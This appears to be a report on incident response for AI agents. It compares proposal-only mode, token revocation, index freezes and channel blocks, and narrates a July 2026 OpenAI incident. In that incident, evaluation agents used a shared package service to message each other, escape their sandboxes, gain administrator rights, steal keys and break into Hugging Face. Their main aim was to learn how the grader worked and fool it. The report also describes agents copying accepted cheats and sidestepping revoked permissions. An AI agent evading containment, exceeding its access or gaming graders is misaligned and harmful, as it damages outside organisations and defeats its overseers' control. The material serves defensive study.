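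Cheating neighbours were more common on problems that invited cheating, so the gap between 44% and 2% does not predict how much cheating a block would prevent. On another problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Experiments in which Vaid changed only what agents could see give stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating. Showing GPT-4.1 one cheat that the system had accepted raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any condition, so cheating also depends on the model.

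Vaid then tested whether the behaviour carried over to a new task. Agents solved a second problem without seeing teammates' work, much as if an operator had just closed the channel. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

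This suggests that a late block protects agents that haven't seen the bad message but does much less for those that have. The shop should close the channel, end every conversation that received the message and start new ones. Someone should read any notes before passing them on, because they can still contain planted instructions.

Hiding a bad message is probably safer than marking it as rejected. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid didn't test whether removing the cheats would have prevented this.

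A complete block between agents also stops warnings, which is a less obvious drawback. In one comparison, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest teammate had also pointed out the faulty test in the team chat. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Operators should therefore keep a one-way channel to the agents open and use it early, because 82% of Vaid's agents cheated despite the warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

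### Messages already on their way

A block on outgoing mail can't recall an email that has reached the recipient's server. It can stop only emails that are still waiting to be sent, and normally almost none are. The shop can change that beforehand by having its mail server delay every email from the agent. If the agent sends 120 emails an hour, a ten-minute delay, which customers will hardly notice, keeps about 20 waiting at any moment. An operator who applies the block can hold all 20 and release the harmless ones later.

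Incoming messages can queue too. When the shop closes the inbox, the harness may already have collected a batch of emails, and the agent will work through them unless someone clears the batch. Closing a link between agents also doesn't cancel tasks already handed over.

### Work that depends on the channel

If the refund agent receives 120 claims an hour, closing its inbox for an eight-hour day leaves 960 unread. Some customers will write again, and others will ask their card company to reverse the payment, which takes the decision away from the shop. Closing outgoing mail is less disruptive because the agent can keep sorting claims and drafting answers, but customers still hear nothing from it. The mail server can send them a fixed acknowledgement without involving the agent.

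An allowlist causes smaller failures that are harder to notice. If the shop forgets to include the courier's tracking site, the agent can't confirm deliveries. It may then refuse valid claims or approve all of them, depending on its instructions for missing information. Testing the list on a few ordinary claims before applying it takes minutes and catches most such omissions.

Links between agents often carry safety checks. If the shop suspects its fraud-checking agent of spreading bad instructions and cuts the link from it, the refund agent stops receiving fraud warnings. Software that treats a missing warning as approval will then pay every claim, including those the fraud check would have caught. Before cutting the link, the shop should set the gateway to hold any refund that arrives without a completed check.

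## Partial containment in practice: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI twice had to contain agents that had found ways to message each other and reach the internet from a closed test environment. The first time, it removed a credential, rebuilt one service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart and went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The second time, OpenAI cut off far more and finally shut down a whole family of models.

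### The test and its shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company ran the test without the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents that needed software got it from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch files from outside. Many agents used the same credential for it. The service therefore connected supposedly isolated agents to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

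Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

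### Warnings in May and June

Agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the package service in mid-May. By May 26, some had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time, so OpenAI knew of the problem by late May, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

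These findings don't seem to have spread widely within the company. OpenAI says that when its responders dealt with the package service in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or realize how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

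### The first response, July 4 to 8

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents brought down the package service. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, added programs and changed settings. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some evaluations.

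A rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. New test runs no longer received the shared credential, and the service blocked the kind of request that had given agents administrator rights. OpenAI also restricted the other requests agents could make to it and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

The rebuilt service started empty, so the message board disappeared too. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's actions, based on a talk the company gave in August. But if the leaders didn't know about the board, its removal was probably a side effect of the rebuild.

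At first the repair seemed to hold. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues could trace started at about 21:00 UTC that day. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they were also exchanging messages through a part of the service that didn't require a credential.

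The main message board began that evening. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face cuts off an unknown intruder

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found a different main motive. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

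On July 11 the agents got their first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, using credentials that users had accidentally made public and flaws in the platform's software. Once they could run commands on one server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

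Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on July 13, and their recorded activity ended at 14:14 UTC, nearly 58 hours after that first disclosure. It also had the agents locked out of a third-party machine they had been using as a base. During this work, the company recovered some of the agents' logs, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It later used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents had read was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests.

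According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face was sensible to replace credentials more widely, because the agents had disguised much of what they sent out. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic. If the company had replaced only the credentials that the search found, the other three quarters would have remained usable.

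Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It could cut the agents off from its own systems but couldn't stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

### The second response, July 19 to 29

OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17, after reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Its own investigation began two days later with a seemingly unrelated alert about unusual activity in the package service.

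By then agents had extensive access to OpenAI's research systems. They had stolen the package service's signing key on July 13, and some of the key material stayed in a part of the service that other agents could read. On July 19 agents running a different unreleased model found it and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI's log of that day shows how much they did between the alert and the first attempt to stop them.

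| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned test task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
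| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The evaluation thus ran for more than five and a half hours after the alert, and the administrator account lasted about eight hours.

In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six workloads that agents had created. They also blocked all ExploitGym runs. OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, then cut their access to the package service and finally removed the service from that environment. It started rebuilding the compromised machines, the database and the storage from scratch.

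Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files they had preserved and asked the company to disable the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It also recognised the name of OpenAI's package server from its investigation. OpenAI learned from this that its agents were behind the break-in, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

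OpenAI then acted on the models themselves. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models and locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it.

The known extent of the incident kept growing. On July 29, six days after reporting the model family shut down, staff found another version still running on a small amount of work. The same day, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four outside services, not just Hugging Face. Anthropic also had to revise its count of incidents after some of its models reached real systems during tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares such cases at three companies, reports that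 Anthropic searched its records and disclosed three incidents in July, then added a fourth in September because the first search had left out some sessions.

### What each lever achieved

Token revocation did little in OpenAI's first response. Removing the shared credential closed the route the agents had used in June, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a credential. In the second response, removing the 22 administrator accounts would not have been enough while agents could still use the stolen signing key.

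Revocation looks more effective at Hugging Face, where its effect is visible in the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that its credential was invalid and told the others. Another considered replacing an expired token for a code-hosting service, found that it lacked the access to do so, and decided to wait. But Hugging Face also cut network access, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate.

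Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same time around 01:30 UTC on July 12, more than a day before Hugging Face acted, so neither measure deserves full credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Hugging Face's cut still mattered because it locked out the remaining agents, which were copying source code that morning.

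The July 6 rebuild worked much like wiping a shared memory, though nobody applied an index freeze as such. It removed the old messages, and no evidence suggests that agents recovered them, but agents started a new board. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about the earlier messages, or even about another board that agents had started the same day. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the old board existed, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication, so clearing the messages could not remove a habit the model had learned. The rebuild also didn't stop agents from writing to the new service, which is how the signing key came to be there on July 19.

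The evidence for channel blocks is better, though still mixed. The July 6 restrictions stopped the agents' first attempts to get out, but agents later escaped through a flaw OpenAI didn't know about. On July 20, OpenAI denied all outbound traffic, which doesn't require knowing which flaw the agents will use. This also cut off the outside services that agents had used to pass some files, which disabling the 311 repositories could not do. OpenAI reports no escapes after that date, but it had already stopped the evaluations, so the block was never tested against the same agents at full activity.

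OpenAI didn't use proposal-only mode. It later ran its automated reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. That is encouraging, but a replay can't show what a persistent agent would have done after a refusal. Review is also harder during a hacking test, because a command that is permitted against a practice target can be a crime against a real company. Raftari argues that the permitted targets therefore have to be written into software rules, not just the agent's instructions.

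Shutting down the model family was the surest measure against the model that had led the attack, and it doesn't seem to have affected OpenAI's customers, since the company had never offered them that model. But it hampered the investigation because Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model or test how it behaved under other conditions. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

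### Why the first response failed

One explanation is that OpenAI's first containment measures were too narrow. Responders closed the flaw they had found but left agents connected to a complicated service that could reach the internet. They couldn't have known about the next flaw, but they could reasonably have expected another successful attack, because agents built to find flaws had just taken over that service. Blocking the service's own outbound traffic would have made ordinary research harder, since some work needed outside packages, but OpenAI could have applied the block only to the hacking tests.

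Another is that the responders misjudged the problem. They treated it as a compromised server and responded competently to that, taking the server offline, keeping the evidence, replacing the server and fixing the vulnerability. If they had seen the problem as agents cooperating across separate tests, repairing the server would have looked like only part of the job.

Raftari stresses that evaluations resumed before OpenAI had put the warnings together into a single account of what was happening. The two-day pause was short, but a longer one would have helped only if staff had used it to connect the May and June findings. Otherwise the same agents would have returned to the same tasks a week later and probably found the same flaw.

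The misjudgement explains the most, because it accounts for both the narrow repair and the early restart. A lack of information doesn't fully explain the misjudgement, since the staff on call on June 27 knew about the message board and the route to other systems and still advised letting the run continue. Even with better internal communication, the company might have made the same decision on July 5. The warnings may have looked less serious because agents are supposed to attack things in a hacking test, but the published record doesn't establish this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes almost nothing about its employees' reasoning.

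The same doubt applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Alerts had reached staff on June 27 and July 5. An earlier alert would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the tests. That is presumably why OpenAI now also tells staff to pause activity they can't quickly clear.

### How far the record can be trusted and applied

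Most of what is public comes from the two companies involved. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it may have misled them. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but no independent investigator has published an assessment of the containment. OpenAI has also not released the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

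The conditions were also unlike those of most deployed agents. OpenAI had told these agents to hack, given some of them far more time to reason than its products allow, and removed the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the production version of OpenAI's coding software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but a large difference is plausible. The incident therefore can't show whether, or how often, a refund agent or a coding assistant would try to work around a block.

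In the failed tests at Anthropic and Google that Raftari examined, models reached real organisations through an internet connection that someone had left open, so they didn't have to break out. Google says its model stopped in all three of its cases, though only after entering the real systems.

Some of the findings depend less on the model. Revoking a credential does not keep any kind of agent out of a service that accepts requests without one, and a key left in shared storage is available to the next agent that looks there. The biggest gap in the record is how much legitimate research OpenAI lost by denying outbound traffic and removing the package service. OpenAI has not published this, so outsiders cannot judge whether a narrower set of cuts would have been enough on July 20.

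## The four levers side by side: what each stops, how fast and at what cost

The four levers act at different points between an incoming email and a payment, so each stops some kinds of harm and misses others. The table applies to a shop that set up all four before the incident.

| Lever | Harm stopped | Harm left | Time to take effect | Ease of reversal | Function lost | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
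| Proposal-only mode | Changes that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Calls that bypass the gateway, bad proposals that look right | Next call | Easy, though old proposals need a fresh check | Speed, since the agent can act only as fast as people review | Adds a record of every held call |
| Token revocation | All use of a service under that token, including by a thief | Use of other credentials | From the next call to more than an hour | Moderate, needs a new grant and token | Everything the token allowed | Leaves the agent's working state intact, may end access to the service's records |
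| Index freeze with quarantine | New entries, and retrieval of bad entries that someone has found | Missed entries, open conversations | Next search, once someone has found the entry | Easy for a quarantine, hard for a rollback | New documents and memories | Keeps the bad entry, but a rollback without a saved copy destroys it |
| Channel block | Content passing through the closed path | Other paths, messages already read or sent | Next message | Easy, but a backlog waits | All work that needs the path | Can keep held messages, can also cut off logs |

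A lever's value also depends on when operators apply it. In their smart-home experiment, Zhan and colleagues also tested an alert that came before the assistant had read the corrupted schedule. Rejecting the schedule had failed when the alert came later, but this time it prevented every bad lamp command, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct.

An agent may also respond to a lever by switching to a different action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes tests in which agents lost permission to publish to a live system without being told. In 11 of 12 runs with three of the models, the agent published instead to a staging environment, which is normally used for testing. In the other run, it stopped. Switching may be harmless in software development, but a refund agent that can't send money might start issuing store credit.

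These levers can disable much more than the agent. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that isolating the database behind a retrieval index can take down a company's live service, and that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to write down the business cost of each option and who may accept that cost. The refund shop, for instance, would need to know whether the search box on its website uses the same index as the agent.

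### Four faults in the refund agent

Suppose someone editing the agent's standing instructions writes "refund the order" instead of "refund the damaged item". A customer with one broken $20 mug in a $200 order now gets $200. The narrowest effective lever is proposal-only mode, limited to refunds on orders with several items. If 12 of the 120 claims an hour are of this kind and each takes two minutes to review, a reviewer needs 24 minutes an hour, and the other 108 claims go through as usual. The reviewer can catch the mistake because the claim mentions a mug and the proposal shows $200. Revoking the payment token would stop the overpayments, but it would also stop the correct refunds, and the overpayments would resume once the agent had a new token.

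If a thief has copied the payment token, the shop should revoke it. Proposal-only mode keeps the agent useful and worked for the faulty prompt, but it wouldn't stop the thief, whose calls go straight to the payment service. The gateway can't hold those calls, and its log looks normal while the thief takes the money. Revocation works only if the service checks that the permission is still valid. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, all 12 writes went through after revocation when nothing checked the permission at the moment of writing. With that check, the system refused all 12 and still accepted 12 legitimate writes.

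For a false policy document in the index, the narrowest effective lever is to quarantine the entry and replace it with a checked one. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested a similar fault by giving agents a memory store that held both a withdrawn policy and its replacement. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials on the two systems that returned both policies, agents took the action that the old policy allowed and the new one prohibited. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, but hiding withdrawn records before the agent read anything reduced it to zero. In a related test where agents had tools, a rule that refused dangerous typed commands left the rate of dangerous tool use unchanged at 17.2%, while hiding the old policy cut it to 2.2%.

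Making the index read-only is a mistake here because the agent continues to read the false document, even though no more bad ones can be added. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), from the risk-management company Kovrr, lists this step as standard. Marking the document as withdrawn may not help either. Graphiti, one of the systems tested, by default returned policies marked as withdrawn and ranked them above their replacements.

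The last fault is customer data leaking through replies, for example when the agent starts to include other customers' addresses in its emails. The narrowest effective lever is an outbound block on text the agent writes. Staff can review those replies as drafts, and the mail server can send a fixed form that contains only the order number, the amount and the date. Restricting the agent to the address on the order would not stop the leak, because its emails could still contain other customers' data.

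Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, showed the same weakness with a coding agent that had to upload reports to an approved service. Planted instructions told the agent to send a secret there too. Cutting off the network stopped all the harm they observed, but it also stopped legitimate uploads, and the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger set of tests. When a separate program delivered requests to approved addresses, both the legitimate uploads and the theft succeeded again. Blocking any message that contained a complete line from the secret file preserved the useful work, but two attacks got through by sending only the secret value from the line.

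Singh and Srinivasa then tried accepting only a report with exactly the permitted content. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. The results show that approving a destination isn't enough, which supports the shop's use of a fixed form that limits the content as well as the recipient. They are too limited to estimate how often data would escape, because these last two tests had only 16 runs in total and the main experiments used a single model.

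### How the levers interfere with each other

If the shop uses proposal-only mode while the false policy is still in the index, the agent will propose 300-day refunds and cite the policy as its reason. A reviewer who looks up the rule in the same index will approve them. Shen and colleagues tested this with three AI agents that shared a store. The reviewing agent answered a separate question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action (96.3%), the reviewer chose it too. Hiding the old policy from all three agents prevented every unsafe choice.

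An employee who remembers the 30-day limit should do much better than those reviewers. A temporary worker might not, so the shop should give reviewers a checked copy of the policy from outside the index.

Quarantine has a similar weakness if the agent can still write notes. Shen and colleagues took cases in which an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision as an ordinary record. When they wrote that decision directly into the memory store, the next agent made the same unsafe choice in 72% of runs, even though the old policy was hidden from it. When the memory software processed the decisions as usual, it kept only 12%, and the next agent chose unsafely in 7.5% of runs. Either way, the shop should stop the agent from writing notes when it quarantines the policy.

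Revoking a token can remove the access that someone needs to undo harm. Suppose 30 wrong refunds are waiting in the payment service's overnight batch and only the agent's token can cancel them. If the shop revokes the token, the refunds will go out. Staff therefore need their own login to the payment service. If they don't have one and nobody has stolen the token, the shop can hold the agent's new refunds at the gateway, use the token to cancel the batch and then revoke the token. If the token has been stolen, waiting to revoke it may cost the shop more than the 30 refunds.

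Kovrr recommends listing in advance which of an agent's actions someone can reverse. A database change can usually be reversed, but a sent email can't. A transfer may be reversible for a limited time, which determines how quickly someone has to cancel the batch.

A complete outbound block may also cut off the agent's logs if the harness sends them to an outside service. Investigators then lose the record of what the agent did during the block, unless the harness also saves the logs locally. If the agent's model runs on a provider's computers, the block can stop the agent altogether because the harness can no longer reach the model. To keep the agent working, the shop has to leave both connections open and accept that data could still leave through them.

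A rollback can destroy information that the shop needs to repair the harm and investigate it. If the agent recorded its promises to customers in its memory, restoring Monday's copy erases the list of people staff have to contact. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an incident, tells responders not to alter the system at all, even to patch it or clean up its configuration. Taken literally, this would also rule out correcting the faulty prompt. When the harm is continuing, saving a copy before changing anything is a better rule.

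### Where published guides disagree

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, part of the island's government, sorts AI incidents into five types and recommends containment steps for each:

- If an agent is misusing its tools, operators should disable them or switch to read-only ones, require approval for high-impact actions, and revoke or replace the agent's credentials.
- If someone has planted instructions, operators should block the source and prevent the agent from retrieving it again. They can also add human approval.
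- If data has been exposed, they should disable the connector or data source involved and let fewer people use the AI feature.
- If other software displays or runs the agent's output unsafely, they should switch off that function.
- If a plugin is compromised, they should disable it and replace any keys it could have reached.

These pairings suit the stolen token and the false policy, but none of the five types clearly covers an honest mistake in the instructions. The closest is tool misuse, and a shop that followed every step for tool misuse would revoke a token when reviewing some of the refunds would have been enough.

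Disabling the source, as advised for exposed data, also differs from holding the agent's replies. It keeps customer records from leaving by any route, but the refund agent can then no longer look up orders. Holding replies lets the agent keep looking them up, and is the narrower choice if email is known to be the only way the records can leave.

AI Investigations, which describes its playbook as untested in the field, uses the same sequence for every type of incident. Responders revoke credentials first, then disconnect the network, then suspend the agent's process with its memory intact, and kill the process only if nothing else works. They should stop at the first step that ends the harm, because each later step tends to destroy more evidence. Reco's *AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, by Nakash, also puts revocation first. That order works well for a stolen token but not for the false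 policy, which revocation leaves in place.

Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* comes closest to the four levers. Its options include disabling a single capability, requiring approval, pausing memory writes and revoking a credential. In its example, an agent creates duplicate support tickets. The team first freezes the ticket tool or requires approval, then checks whether a ticket already exists before anyone tries again. The same check would keep the shop from paying a refund twice.

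CoSAI's advice depends on how the system is built. It tells operators to quarantine data sources in a retrieval system, reset a model's memory if it has one, and disable an agent's tools. For planted instructions, the response also depends on how they arrived. Responders suspend the session if a user typed them, filter the retrieved documents if they came from the web, and take the agent offline if they are in its configuration. Taking the agent offline makes sense against an attacker who can edit the configuration, but it is more than the shop needs for a badly worded sentence.

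The sources disagree most sharply over whether to shut the agent down. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an Australian playbook, calls mechanical shutdown "the only reliable containment" and follows it with revocation and network isolation. AI Investigations treats killing the process as the last resort, and Tech Jacks Solutions also says that not every incident needs a kill switch.

Securight's claim is too strong, since revocation, like a shutdown, doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, and a shutdown alone leaves copied tokens valid. Where the operators control the machine, suspending the process can satisfy both sides because it stops the agent and preserves its memory.

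Kovrr considers containment the easy part and says a competent team can do it in minutes. OpenAI's experience in July contradicts this, since agents kept running for more than five hours after the alert. Kovrr is more convincing on who should respond. Many agent incidents have no attacker, so a security team may spend its first hours looking for an intruder who doesn't exist. At the shop, the person who maintains the agent's instructions would probably find the faulty sentence in them sooner.

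### What researchers have and haven't compared

No published study seems to have compared all four levers on the same incidents, so the comparison table relies on how each mechanism works, separate tests and individual cases.

Zhan and colleagues came closest in their smart-home experiment, which included counterparts to three of the levers. They also tried cutting the faulty agent's links to other agents, but this still let through 11 of the 13 bad commands after the late alert. They didn't include a mode in which people approve proposals, so their results can't show when human review is worth the time.

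Xiao and colleagues tested incident response on three kinds of agent and reported success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. They measured containment and recovery together and did not compare individual levers. The agent also carried out the containment steps itself, using its own tools, so the results provide little evidence about controls that have to work when the agent doesn't cooperate.

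*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority in steps as its behaviour gets worse, by narrowing its permissions, lowering its limits or requiring more approvals. This is close to choosing the narrowest effective lever automatically, but the prototype tests didn't cover these stepwise reductions.

There is little research on how to respond to attacks on agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of such attacks, catalogued 452 safeguards and classed only 14 as corrective and two as recovery measures. It found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in the literature, 382 of which had never been evaluated.

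## Choosing a lever when the extent of the harm is unknown

Picking the narrowest effective lever is fairly easy once someone knows what has gone wrong. Suppose the shop's staff know only that refunds are going to an unfamiliar card. A thief may have copied only the refund agent's payment token, or an intruder may hold the credentials of all the shop's agents and also be taking customer records and ordering stock. The two incidents look the same at first, and revoking the payment token stops the refunds in both.

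Staff have to choose a lever before they know how far the harm extends. Most of the harm may continue if they choose a narrow lever, which causes little disruption, while a wide one causes much more and may turn out to have been unnecessary. Staff can use a short calculation to see what the choice depends on.

### Expected loss per hour

For each lever, the staff can add what it costs to what it is likely to leave running:

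L = c + Σ p<sub>i</sub> × h<sub>i</sub> × r<sub>i</sub>

Here L is the expected loss per hour, and c is the loss per hour that the lever itself causes, mostly lost work. Each i is a hypothesis about how far the harm extends. For each hypothesis, p<sub>i</sub> is its probability, h<sub>i</sub> is the harm per hour if nobody acts, and r<sub>i</sub> is the share of that harm the lever fails to stop.

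The figures below are invented. With probability p the harm is wide and costs $100,000 an hour. Otherwise it is narrow, and all three levers stop it completely, so only the wide harm adds to the loss.

| Lever | Cost per hour | Wide harm left | Loss at p = 0.05 | Loss at p = 0.2 | Loss at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one token | $500 | 90% | $5,000 | $18,500 | $36,500 |
| Wide cut: revoke all tokens and block outbound traffic | $6,000 | 20% | $7,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
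| Shut down every agent | $12,000 | None | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

At p = 0.2, revoking one token has an expected loss of $500 + 0.2 × $100,000 × 0.9 = $18,500. The cheapest lever has the highest expected loss and the wide cut has the lowest, even though the harm is probably narrow.

The best choice changes where two levers have the same expected loss. If p is the probability of wide harm, revoking one token and making the wide cut have the same expected loss when 500 + 90,000p = 6,000 + 20,000p, so p is about 0.08. The wide cut and a shutdown have the same expected loss at p = 0.30. So the shop should revoke one token if it thinks wide harm is less than about 8% likely, make the wide cut between 8% and 30%, and shut everything down above 30%.

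Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely in the first hour, but the shop only needs to know which of the three ranges the probability falls in. A rough estimate of the harm rate is also enough, because at p = 0.2 the wide cut remains the best choice for any rate between about $39,000 and $150,000 an hour. The choice is more sensitive to how much the wide cut leaves running. A shutdown would be cheaper if that share were above 30% instead of 20%. Responders rarely know the share because it depends on routes they haven't found yet.

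### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula treats a dollar of lost business and a dollar of harm alike, so h should count only the harm that remains after repair. If the agent has issued store credit by mistake, the shop can cancel it and lose little, but it can't get a customer's address back from a thief. Suppose the wide harm is leaked records, and the shop puts that harm at $300,000 an hour because a leak is permanent. Both switch points fall to a third of their earlier values, about 0.03 and 0.10. At p = 0.2, a shutdown is now the best choice, at $12,000 against $18,000 for the wide cut.

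The option with the lower expected loss can also carry a risk of a loss that the business would not survive. Over ten hours at p = 0.2 and the original harm rate, the wide cut has an expected loss of $100,000, compared with $120,000 for a shutdown, but it has a one-in-five chance of costing $260,000. A shop with $150,000 in reserve could not cover that loss, so it should pay for the shutdown.

Irreversible harm isn't always serious. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system was supposed to allow. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The removal was unfair to that customer, but it would hardly justify shutting down every agent a company runs.

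Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices mature, to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance is about planning a deployment and doesn't cover how much lost work responders should accept in an emergency, but in the formula its priorities amount to giving c less weight than h.

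The guidance is more specific about preparation. It recommends that organisations rate each of an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. An agent should need a person's approval for high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, and for any deletion of logs. An organisation that had done this would already have rough values for h when an incident began.

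The same priority can guide the choice between levers with similar expected losses. If staff turn out to have overreacted, a revoked token or a closed channel is easier to restore than memories lost in a rollback.

The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, but also that they keep some functions running when something fails. These recommendations can conflict when the extent of the harm is unknown. An organisation can follow both only if it has decided beforehand which functions are safe to keep running.

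### Harm that grows

So far the wide harm has stayed at $100,000 an hour. Suppose it doubles instead, to $200,000 in the second hour and $400,000 in the third, for a total of $700,000. At p = 0.2 the three-hour losses are:

- $127,500 if the shop revokes one token
- $46,000 if it makes the wide cut and the remaining fifth of the harm keeps doubling
- $36,000 if it shuts everything down
- $30,000 if it makes the wide cut and this also stops the growth

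Whether the wide cut beats a shutdown now depends on whether it stops the growth.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* offers a way to think about this when bad instructions spread from agent to agent. It considers networked agents, which can send messages and write to shared memory, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. The table shows how many other agents one contaminated agent contaminates, on average, before someone removes it. These numbers are invented too.

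| Contaminated agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Contamination would die out among networked agents alone, because each one contaminates fewer than one other, and the same is true among isolated agents. But each kind also contaminates the other, and the combined growth factor (the largest eigenvalue of the table) is 1.092, so each round of contamination is on average about 9% larger than the one before. In a second version, operators isolate messages, hold imported content and remove contaminated agents faster. All four rates fall, the growth factor drops to 0.381, and the spread dies out.

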